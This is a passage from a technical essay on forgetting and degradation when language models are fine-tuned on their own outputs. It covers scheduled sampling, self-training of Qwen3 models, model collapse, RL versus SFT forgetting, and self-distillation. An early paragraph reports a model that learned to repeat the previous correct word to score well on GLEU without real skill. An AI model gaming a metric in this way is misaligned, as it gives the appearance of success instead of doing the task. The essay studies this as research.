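A model can also score well without skill. Casas, Fonollosa and Costa-jussà (2018), in *A Differentiable BLEU Loss. Analysis and First Results*, trained a Transformer to maximise GLEU, a close relative of BLEU, while giving it correct prefixes. The model soon learned to repeat the previous correct word at every step, which reproduces the human sentence one position late and scores very well. At test time there were no correct words to repeat, and the model did very badly. Ordinary training and scheduled sampling don't reward this copying, because both score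 each word at its own position.

These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the loss than on whether it happened. The comparison tests both models the same way, so any penalty equally large for both cancels out. Before scheduled sampling, correct prefixes raised BLEU by about 2 points despite the penalty, much as they had for Wu and colleagues. BLEU could account for the whole loss only if scheduled sampling left each guess about as good as before but made the guesses fit together much less well. It is more likely that the predictions got worse and BLEU exaggerated the decline.

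### Overwritten weights or conflicting targets

A real decline could still have more than one cause. The arithmetic network of 1989 had enough capacity for both sets of sums, but training on the second set overwrote weights needed for the first. In scheduled sampling, by Huszár's argument, the targets conflict. In the toy language with hot and cold drinks, the best probability for "tea" after "hot" is 0.9 if a person wrote "hot" and 0.5 if the model did, but the model's input is the same in both cases. Even a model with no earlier training to forget would therefore learn to predict poorly from correct prefixes.

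In Bengio and colleagues' speech experiment, the model trained only on its own predicted labels did badly when given correct prefixes. Forgetting can't explain this, because the model had never learned to use correct prefixes.

Conflicting targets don't fully explain the translation result. If a model ignored its prefix, correct prefixes would not change its output or its score. The speech model trained on its own labels did have nearly equal error rates with and without them. But in translation, correct prefixes lowered BLEU by 4 to 5 points, which weaker reliance on the prefix cannot explain alone. Either the models had become worse at continuing human prefixes in particular, or their BLEU scores fell because they followed the prefix only partway, as in the "took took" example. The speech experiment counted errors label by label and found no reversal, so BLEU may well be the cause, though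 speech labels and translations are very different outputs.

Another result from Xu and colleagues suggests that conflicting targets are a cause. When they kept the share of human words at one half throughout fine-tuning, ordinary BLEU fell 4.0 to 4.9 points below that of the original models. If the only problem were too little practice with human words, a constant half should have prevented much of the loss, as mixing the ones and the twos did for the arithmetic network. But this comparison is loose, because a prefix in which half the words are human is not a correct prefix, and Xu and colleagues did not test these models with correct ones.

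Whatever the cause, the model has lost an ability by training on something new, and in that sense it has forgotten. The remedy depends on the cause. Protecting the right weights can prevent overwriting, but a conflict between targets goes away only if the targets change.

The EWC result might seem to settle the matter in favour of overwriting, but conflicting targets predict it too. The penalty approximates the loss on correct prefixes, so adding it resembles adding more practice with them. If the practice has $w$ times the weight of the scheduled-sampling loss, the effective share of human prefixes rises from $a$ to

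$$a'=\frac{a+w}{1+w}$$

With $a=0$ and $w=1$, the effective share is one half. In the toy language, the best prediction of "tea" after "hot" then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, halfway back to the correct 0.9. Under both explanations, we should therefore expect a partial recovery like the one in translation. EWC would also reduce a loss that came from BLEU, because it keeps the model closer to the original in every respect.

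The result does show that the models could have translated better without losing so much. With EWC, the German–English Transformer gained 3.33 points with correct prefixes and 0.54 points in free-running generation, so much of the loss brought no benefit.

Korakakis and Vlachos do not compare EWC with a uniform penalty on all parameter changes, so it is unclear whether the importance estimates mattered. A simpler alternative would be to keep training on the human translations with teacher forcing during scheduled sampling. EWC was designed for cases where the old data is no longer available, but scheduled sampling still uses these translations. Xu and colleagues' method keeps the full teacher-forcing loss in this way. It adds a second loss on translations that the model generates entirely on its own, in which each word of the human translation can match whatever position it fits best. Without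 any schedule, the method raised ordinary BLEU by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Xu and colleagues did not report scores with correct prefixes, which would show whether it also prevents forgetting.

### Measurements that could decide

The easiest measurement, which needs no further training, is the average log-probability that each model assigns to the human words after correct prefixes, before and after scheduled sampling. The average should be clearly lower after scheduled sampling if the models really predict worse, and about the same if the apparent forgetting is an artifact of BLEU. Counting how often the most probable word is the right one would be almost as informative and easier to interpret.

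The models in the "after" columns had received additional training, but Korakakis and Vlachos also report no control model trained for the same number of additional steps with teacher forcing. Such a model would show whether additional training alone caused the loss. That is unlikely for a loss of 6 points, since teacher forcing trains the skill that the test measures, although overfitting to a small dataset could cause some decline. The control matters more for the improvement in ordinary BLEU, because a gain of 0.57 points is small enough that further teacher forcing might have produced part of it.

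One could test whether overwriting or conflicting targets cause the drop in performance by marking the words in each prefix that the model generated. The marks would distinguish generated words from correct ones, so the same prefix would no longer require two different predictions. Most of the drop should disappear if conflicting targets cause it, but should largely remain if overwriting does, because the model would still train on few unmarked prefixes late in the schedule.

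It is also unknown whether forgetting requires the model's own words. Bengio and colleagues trained their captioning model with random vocabulary words in place of self-generated ones, but they scored only its ordinary output. Training a translation model the same way and then testing it with correct prefixes would answer the question. If random words caused as much forgetting, the problem would be training on unreliable prefixes in general, not just self-generated ones.

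## Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers

Scheduled sampling always used human-written words as targets, but in October 2025 Kevin Lu of Thinking Machines fine-tuned a model entirely on its own answers. Lu gave Qwen3-32B, a chat model with 32 billion parameters, the prompts from Tulu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction-following requests. The model answered at temperature 1, which means it drew each token with exactly the probability it had calculated. Lu then used SFT to train the same model on all the answers, right or wrong. Its score fell on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

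According to the essay, fine-tuning lowered the score at every practical learning rate (the size of the training steps). The essay doesn't give the size of the drop, and it shows a curve for only one learning rate, which Lu had chosen for earlier runs because it worked well there. When the rate decreased steadily to zero, the score eventually stopped falling but didn't return to its original level.

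### Teaching Qwen3-8B company documents

In the earlier runs, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on its internal documents because it wanted an assistant that knew them and still followed instructions. To limit forgetting, the company mixed in answers that Qwen3-8B had written to Tulu 3 prompts before the training.

| Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
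| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% self-generated chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the distillation stage, the fine-tuned model wrote new answers to Tulu 3 prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B scored each token. This restored most of the lost instruction-following. The score on the documents also rose, although this stage used none of them.

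The fall from 85 to 45 per cent is ordinary forgetting, since training on the documents doesn't reinforce following instructions. The chat answers prevented most of it. Answers from Qwen3-8B itself worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, so using text close to the model's own distribution helped. But no mixture kept the original score, even when it was all self-generated chat. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the model still forgot and also learned less about the documents.

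### Why the average update is zero

It is surprising that a model gets worse from its own answers, because, as already noted, such training produces no change on average. This holds for whole answers as well as single words. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$. Training on $y$ moves the parameters along the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y)$. If the model itself draws the answers, the average of this gradient is

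$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $p_\theta(y)$ cancels. This leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, call this kind of self-training a fixed point. The result holds whether or not the answers are good. If the model makes a certain mistake 30 per cent of the time, then about 30 per cent of the training answers contain it, and training on them doesn't, on average, make the mistake more or less common.

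The identity holds only on average, and a real batch is finite. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.01. With a step of size $\eta$, training raises the word's raw score by $0.99\eta$ each time the model draws it and lowers the score by $0.01\eta$ each time the model draws another word. The average change is $0.01\times0.99\eta-0.99\times0.01\eta=0$. But the chance that 100 samples don't include the word is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

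| Occurrences in 100 samples | Chance | Effect of training on the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Less likely |
| 1 | 37% | No change |
| 2 or more | 26% | More likely |

The average number of occurrences is one, but any training run gets only one of these outcomes, and the same random variation occurs for thousands of words in thousands of contexts. The usual optimisers can make this worse. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter whose gradient is only noise still takes substantial steps.

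### What a fixed dataset does to a drifting model

Thinking Machines blames the damage on the drift mentioned in the first section. In its account, noisy updates gradually make the stored answers off-policy, and errors then build up as they do in other off-policy training.

The problem with this explanation is that once the model has moved, the average update is no longer zero and points back towards the original. If the word's probability has slipped from 0.01 to 0.005, the word still makes up about 1 per cent of the stored answers, so training tends to raise its probability again. More generally, *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that SFT on a model's answers minimises forward KL from that model, so the average loss is lowest when the current model matches the original. Thinking Machines relied on the same effect when it mixed self-generated chat into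 the company documents. There is also direct evidence that the pull is strong. In the essay *Why does off model SFT degrade capabilities*, models that had lost abilities through training on another model's text usually recovered quickly after further training on ordinary chat answers they had written before the damage.

If old answers pull the model back on average, the damage must come from noise in the samples, steps too large for the noise to average out, or repeated training on the same answers until the model memorises their random details. A model with one adjustable score shows how the first two work together. It chooses between "long" and "short", initially with a probability of 50 per cent each, and takes one step of size 0.02 after each sampled word. The table shows how far its probability typically is from 50 per cent, in percentage points.

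| Updates | Words drawn from the original model | Words drawn from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | about 20 |

When the original model generates the words, the error levels off, because training pulls the probability back more strongly the further it moves from its original value. Steps four times as large would double the level at which the error settles, to about 5 points. If the current model generates the words instead, nothing pulls the probability back, and it keeps wandering further away.

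The first column assumes that every word is a fresh draw. If training repeats the same 100 words many times, and 55 of them happen to be "long", the model settles near 55 per cent no matter how small the steps are. Smaller steps reduce the noise, but only more samples or fewer passes prevent memorisation.

Part of the company's explanation still holds despite this objection. The stored answers correct the model only after prefixes that the original model wrote. Once the model has drifted, it writes somewhat different prefixes, and the SFT data doesn't include the original's continuations of those. On-policy distillation provides that correction, because the original scores text that the drifted model writes. The damage might therefore be partly exposure bias. IFEval cannot distinguish this from forgetting, because the model continues from its own prefixes throughout the test.

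Correct prefixes help to separate the two here as well. Forward KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts the original's words when the original also wrote the prefix. Thinking Machines tracked it in the Qwen3-32B run, and it got worse along with IFEval. The model's predictions from correct prefixes had therefore changed, so exposure bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The essay doesn't give the size of this change or compare how well the fine-tuned model predicts the training answers and new answers from the original model. If it had memorised the training answers, it would predict them better than the new ones.

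### Noise, step size and repeated passes

Qwen3-32B's score stopped falling when the learning rate decreased, which is some evidence that large steps keep the model some distance from the original. In the runs with company documents, the IFEval score even began to recover as the rate approached zero, though never completely. The steps could have become too small for the model to return fully to the original, or the model could have memorised its data. The essay doesn't compare different numbers of answers, batch sizes or passes through the data, so the effects of noise and memorisation remain untested.

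*Temperature, Not Knowledge*, by Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), directly compares different numbers of training passes. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this with the same questions for five rounds. In the standard version, they trained it on each answer twice and used top-p truncation, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covers 95 per cent of the probability. They then removed the second pass and the truncation one at a time and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is low when the model nearly always makes the same choices.

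| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated samples | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact samples | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated samples | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated samples | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact samples | 100.3% |

Repetition caused most of the entropy loss. The run with half the answers took as many training steps as the one-pass run but lost twice as much entropy, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. Truncation caused the rest of the loss, and its effect was self-reinforcing. At the start, one token was so likely at 73 per cent of positions that truncation removed all the others, and after five rounds this was true at 90 per cent. Repetition could explain the result for Qwen3-32B, but truncation can't, because that model sampled without it.

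In the one-pass run with exact samples, the model's entropy stayed the same, as expected from the zero average, though Sumit and colleagues did this run only once. The model still drifted in other ways. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions initially matched its accuracy but fell to about 7 points below it.

These experiments measured confidence rather than instruction-following. Under standard self-training, accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but accuracy on the fifth of answers the model was most confident in fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. The type of test may explain why overall accuracy fell so little while IFEval scores dropped. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), which examined ordinary SFT, found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model has to generate an answer. It also found that severe damage began only above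 a critical learning rate. If training on self-generated answers has the same effect, a low enough rate should do little harm, and the claim that every practical rate lowers IFEval scores needs support from the scores at each rate.

Work on human text explains how repetition could make a model worse and why it often doesn't. If a context occurs in the data with only one continuation, each pass makes that continuation more likely and every alternative less likely. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in small models with an added memory for short word sequences, which got worse with each pass at predicting continuations they had not seen. The same Transformer without the added memory got better at it, and the total probability it gave to continuations found only in the test text rose from 1.3 to 6 per cent over four passes. But that model was still learning English from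 scratch, so it could learn more from a second pass, whereas Qwen3-32B could learn nothing new from its own answers except the random quirks of the sample.

*TMS* (2026) proposes that forgetting in general happens because the data stays fixed while the model moves away from it, an explanation that resembles the one from Thinking Machines. As evidence, it reports that when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, the loss on held-out examples reached its minimum at step 1,000 and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Ordinary memorisation produces the same two curves. The targets were also reference solutions, so training would have moved the model towards them from the first step.

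### When unfiltered answers improve a model

Training on unfiltered answers can greatly improve a model if the sampling settings change what it learns. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple, Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and was then fine-tuned on all of them, correct or not. Its first-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent.

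The zero average doesn't apply here because the solutions were not exact samples. The sampler used a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. It then kept at most the 20 most likely tokens, and of those only the smallest set covering 80 per cent of the probability. If one token still has 85 per cent after the temperature change, the sampler always picks it, and training pushes the alternatives towards zero. If four tokens have about 25 per cent each, all four survive and training preserves the choice between them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues argue that this suits code, where some positions allow only one correct symbol and others allow several reasonable approaches. Changing the temperature of the original model without training gave at most 43.5 per cent.

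One test used a temperature of 2 and no truncation, and about 62 per cent of the outputs contained no usable code. Training on this text still raised the score to 48.1 per cent. The improvement therefore depends much more on how the sampler reshapes the probabilities than on whether the answers are correct. Methods that keep only correct answers also change the target, but they add information about which answers are right.

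The Apple experiments are also relevant to what went wrong at Thinking Machines. The main run used 2,500 batches of 32 sequences, or about eight passes through the solutions, with a small peak learning rate of 0.000005. The model's general knowledge score changed by only 0.1 points, and its mathematics scores by less than 2. A large model can therefore go through repeated passes with little broad damage, at least at a low learning rate, though Zhang, Bai and colleagues did not test the model on IFEval.

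Smaller models fared worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 31.7 per cent on writing shell commands. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7 to 0.3 per cent on a mathematics competition, because it often wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number. This failure to follow instructions came from training only on the model's own programming answers. Even exact samples do not protect behaviour that the prompts never elicit, because noise can change that behaviour and the stored answers contain no examples that would correct it.

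### Repeated self-training and model collapse

Lu's model trained on answers from a single source, the original Qwen3-32B. In repeated self-training, each generation learns from answers written by the one before, so an accident in one sample becomes part of the source of the next. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the process as a chain:

$$p_{\text{real}}\to p_1\to p_2\to\cdots\to p_T$$

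A model $p_1$ is trained on human data, $p_2$ is trained on samples from $p_1$, and so on. Over the generations, the output becomes narrower, rare content disappears, and eventually performance falls. Shumailov and colleagues made this result widely known as model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same can happen when a pretrained model is fine-tuned repeatedly on its own output. It lists three sources of error that add up over the generations: the sample is finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best parameters.

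Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse. If each generation draws 100 words from the last and copies their frequencies exactly, the word with a probability of 0.01 can never come back once it is missing from a sample, because its probability is then zero.

| Generation | Chance that the word has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

The average over many such chains stays at 1 per cent in every generation, as the zero gradient implies. After ten generations, the word has vanished from 84 per cent of the chains and is, on average, about six times as common as it was originally in the rest. If every generation drew its sample from the original model instead, the word would be missing from 37 per cent of the samples, but it would usually return in the next generation. Real language models lose words more slowly because they rarely give a word a probability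 of exactly zero and can generalise its use from similar contexts.

The main reply to the collapse result is that developers can keep the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) uses "Replace" for training each generation only on the newest samples, and "Accumulate" for adding the new samples to everything collected so far. In the example, if the original 100 words include the rare one and each generation adds 100 more, the rare word still makes up at least 1 in 1,100 after ten generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that accumulation prevents collapse.

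*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an opposing argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, because the human share keeps shrinking. The 2026 paper on vanishing data addresses this in a simple case, where each generation estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution. It derives a criterion for whether the estimates collapse or remain stable, and shows that they can remain stable even as the share of real data approaches zero, without the real data being labeled. It is an open question whether the criterion applies to language models, which can also lose rare words, a problem that the simple case doesn't include.

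In practice, new human text keeps appearing, so *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds both human and self-generated text in each generation of its simulations. It also changes the loss to ignore tokens that the model predicts with high confidence. Sumit and colleagues report that with this loss, a model can train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before it collapses.

When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with human reference answers, however, entropy grew by 31 per cent per round instead of shrinking, and the model's confidence ended up 19 points below its accuracy. The model's accuracy was 56.9 per cent, almost the same as after training on its own answers alone.

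## Whether training on current self-generated answers prevents forgetting

Lu's Qwen3-32B got worse after training on unfiltered answers it had written before training began. By contrast, Chen and colleagues reported in October 2025 that models that kept writing new answers during training learned new tasks and forgot very little. This suggested that current self-generated answers protect old abilities. Several studies from 2026 dispute this, because a lower learning rate often gives much the same protection regardless of where the answers came from.

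### Answers from another model, from the start and from the present

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 2.5. Each run taught one target task: following checkable instructions (IFEval), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a total (Countdown). Forgetting was the average drop on the other two tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. The training methods differed in who wrote the answers, and when:

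- In SFT, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the answers, and only correct ones went into the training set.
- In Self-SFT, the model itself wrote five answers to each question before training and then learned from the correct ones.
- In Iterative-SFT, the current model wrote a new set of answers at the start of every pass through the questions.
- In reinforcement learning, the current model wrote new answers for every update.

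The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of five are right, the average reward is 0.4, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4, before rescaling.

The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

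| Model and target task | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

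SFT on Countdown also made the model worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6 per cent of the time before training, 42.0 per cent after GRPO on Countdown, and 0 per cent after SFT. The SFT examples may be partly responsible, since *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* notes that the released Countdown answers contain no reasoning.

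Training a model on its own answers did not prevent forgetting if the model had written them all before training began. After Self-SFT on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after ordinary SFT. Iterative-SFT, which updates the answers during training, matched or beat SFT on the target task with little or no forgetting, but Chen and colleagues tested it only with the Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU.

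In one experiment, SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than the GRPO run itself. Those answers were no longer on-policy for the model being trained, so protection against forgetting doesn't require perfectly current data.

GRPO differs from SFT in other ways, and Chen and colleagues tested two of them. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. GRPO also compares each answer with the group average. Training Llama 3.1 8B with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without this comparison, raised its MMLU score by only 8.6 points but also caused no forgetting. Chen and colleagues therefore favored the source of the answers as the explanation.

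### Old and new knowledge as two bell curves

The result is surprising because reinforcement learning might be expected to lose old knowledge more readily than SFT. SFT minimises forward KL, while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking.

Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation where every answer is a point on a line. The ideal model has 75 per cent of its probability in a bell curve around −3, which stands for old knowledge, and 25 per cent in another around 3.5, which stands for the new task. They trained the model until its coverage of the new curve had risen by 0.9, where 1 is complete coverage, then measured how much coverage of the old curve it had lost.

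A model that consists of a single bell curve has to leave the old position to reach the new one. It lost 0.64 of its old coverage with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL, which fits the usual expectation that reverse KL causes more forgetting. A model with two curves can keep one in place and move the other. When it started with 75 per cent of its probability around −3.5 and 25 per cent around 0.5, it lost 0.12 of the old coverage with forward KL. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost unchanged.

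Forward KL causes forgetting here because all its training samples come from the new curve. The model can make those samples more likely by moving the second curve towards them, but also by shifting probability from the first curve to the second. Raising the second curve's share from 25 to 50 per cent doubles the probability of every point under it, and there are no old samples to raise the loss as the first curve shrinks.

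The simulation supports a narrower claim than the language-model experiments do. Reverse KL also began to forget when the second curve started further from the new task. Forward KL, the version that forgot, also used a learning rate 15 times as large as reverse KL's (0.15 rather than 0.01), and it did not reach the new task at the lower rate.

### Distance from the starting model

A month earlier, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) had reported in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. They proposed that forgetting depends on a single factor, how far training moves the model's answers to the new questions, measured by the KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one. In their account, reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

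Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, right answer A with probability 0.3 and right answer B with probability 0.1. Deleting the wrong answer and rescaling the others gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions containing only right answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence to the starting distribution, which is 0.92 in this example. If a teacher always wrote B, a student that copied the teacher would have a divergence of 2.30 and be no more accurate. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers in this way at each step. Under idealised conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet, it ends at the solution nearest to the starting distribution that the model can represent.

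Researchers tested whether KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting, using a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They trained it further on only the digits, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even number and any odd digit as correct for an odd one. One version of SFT labelled every even number 0 and every odd number 1, an arbitrary choice that moved the model far from its original predictions, while reinforcement learning could settle on any correct labels. Across hundreds of runs, KL divergence on the digits explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights, scaled by the Fisher information that EWC uses, explained 58 per cent. When the SFT labels came from the correct distribution closest to the original model's, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement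 learning.

In language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried a version of reinforcement learning that trained only on right answers, sampled afresh at every step. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which trains on fixed sets of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore did not come from learning from wrong answers.

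Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across their two smallest models, three methods and three tasks.

| Model | Training | KL divergence from the start | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Self-SFT | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SFT | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
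| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |

GRPO moved both models least and caused the least forgetting, as *RL's Razor* predicts. On Countdown, it reached 70.6 with the Llama model without any forgetting. But Self-SFT caused more forgetting than SFT, even though it moved each model less. The correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting may understate their link, because it pools tasks with very different divergences. Pooling can't explain the Self-SFT reversal within MMLU, though the estimates come from only 100 questions each.

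Self-SFT is also a problem for the theory. It trains on the starting model's correct answers, which are samples from the nearest distribution in the example above. If a model could represent any distribution and learn it perfectly, Self-SFT and reinforcement learning would reach the same distribution. The extra forgetting must therefore come from how the model learns. It might memorise a finite set of answers or take steps that are too large, the same two possible causes as in the Qwen3-32B experiment.

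### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for such cases. SDFT uses one model as both student and teacher, but only the teacher sees the examples.

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
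2. The teacher receives the question, the example and the student's answer. At each position, it gives its probabilities for the next word.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's.

The loss in the experiments was

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

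where $x$ is the question, $c$ the example, $y$ the student's answer and $y_{<t}$ the part of it before position $t$. The student has parameters $\theta$ and the teacher $\phi$. After each update, $\phi$ becomes $\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\phi$, with a small $\alpha$ such as 0.01. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with reverse KL but found that forward KL, shown here, worked better.

Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and the student has generated "2 + 3". It gives "=" a probability of 0.8 and "×" a probability of 0.2. The teacher, which is also given a correct solution, assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this position is 1.15, and the update lowers the student's score for "=" and raises its score for "×".

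The prefixes and targets are therefore both self-generated, but the targets contain information from a person. Scheduled sampling had no expert to show what should follow the model's own words. In SDFT, the model that has read the example does this, which works only if it can use the example well. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 per cent of the tasks without examples and all of them with examples. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 at 14 billion.

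Shenfeld and colleagues report that models trained with SDFT learned each of three skills without significant harm to old abilities, while SFT caused substantial forgetting. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT but lost them with SFT. SDFT also worked better for teaching facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89 per cent of test questions fully correctly with SDFT and 80 per cent with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, it scored 98 per cent with SDFT and 80 per cent with SFT.

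These gains took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Keeping the teacher fixed gave worse results, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable. More importantly for the comparison of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the highest score on the new task, regardless of their effect on the old ones.

### When the teacher has read the solution

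Training a student model to match a teacher that has seen the answer may also teach the student to stop searching for it. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, applied this kind of training to five models that reason at length before answering, using a teacher that saw a full solution to each training problem. They then tested the models on three mathematics competitions, allowing up to 38,912 tokens per answer.

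All five models got worse. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent, a relative drop of 17 per cent, while OLMo-7B-Think fell only from 61.2 to 60.4. Experiments with a different teacher for Qwen3-1.7B show what caused the decline.

| Teacher | Teacher sees the solution | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
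| Qwen3-1.7B itself | Yes | 30.8% |

The student wrote its own training answers in all three trained versions, so this alone was not enough to prevent forgetting. The 4,096-token limit on training answers was far below the limit in the tests, but it cannot fully explain the forgetting, because a larger teacher that was not shown the solution improved the student under the same limit. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm than showing it the full solution.

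Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher with the solution discourages the student from reconsidering. In one correct answer, this teacher gave the word "but" a far lower probability than the student had, just as the student was about to check its work. After training with the larger informed teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.9. Students trained by informed teachers also wrote shorter answers, and they matched or beat the original models when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse only when the limit allowed long reasoning, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

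Shenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite with Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions. Its accuracy rose from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent with SDFT and fell to 23.5 per cent with SFT, whose examples contained no reasoning. The two results are compatible, since Olmo was also the model least affected in the mathematics experiments, and answering medical questions may depend less on reconsidering earlier steps than solving competition problems does. Kaur and colleagues did not test whether the models lost unrelated abilities, so their results don't contradict the claim that SDFT protects those. But they show that a model can lose its old way of working through problems while it trains on its own text.

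### Choosing settings that preserve old abilities

In November 2026, Nirmit Joshi, Nathan Srebro and Eran Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from its settings. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B learned to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64 examples, it scored 67.4 per cent on the new task, but its average on old tasks fell from 65.0 to 54.3. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, it scored 66.3 per cent on the new task, and its old-task average fell only to 63.5.

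The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. Anyone who picked the setting with the best score on the new task would have accepted the forgetting for one more correct answer. SDFT did slightly better than both, with 67.4 per cent on tool use and 64.4 per cent on old tasks.

Joshi and colleagues also reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. Each cell shows the change on the target task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

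| Model and target task | SFT, larger steps | SFT, smaller steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
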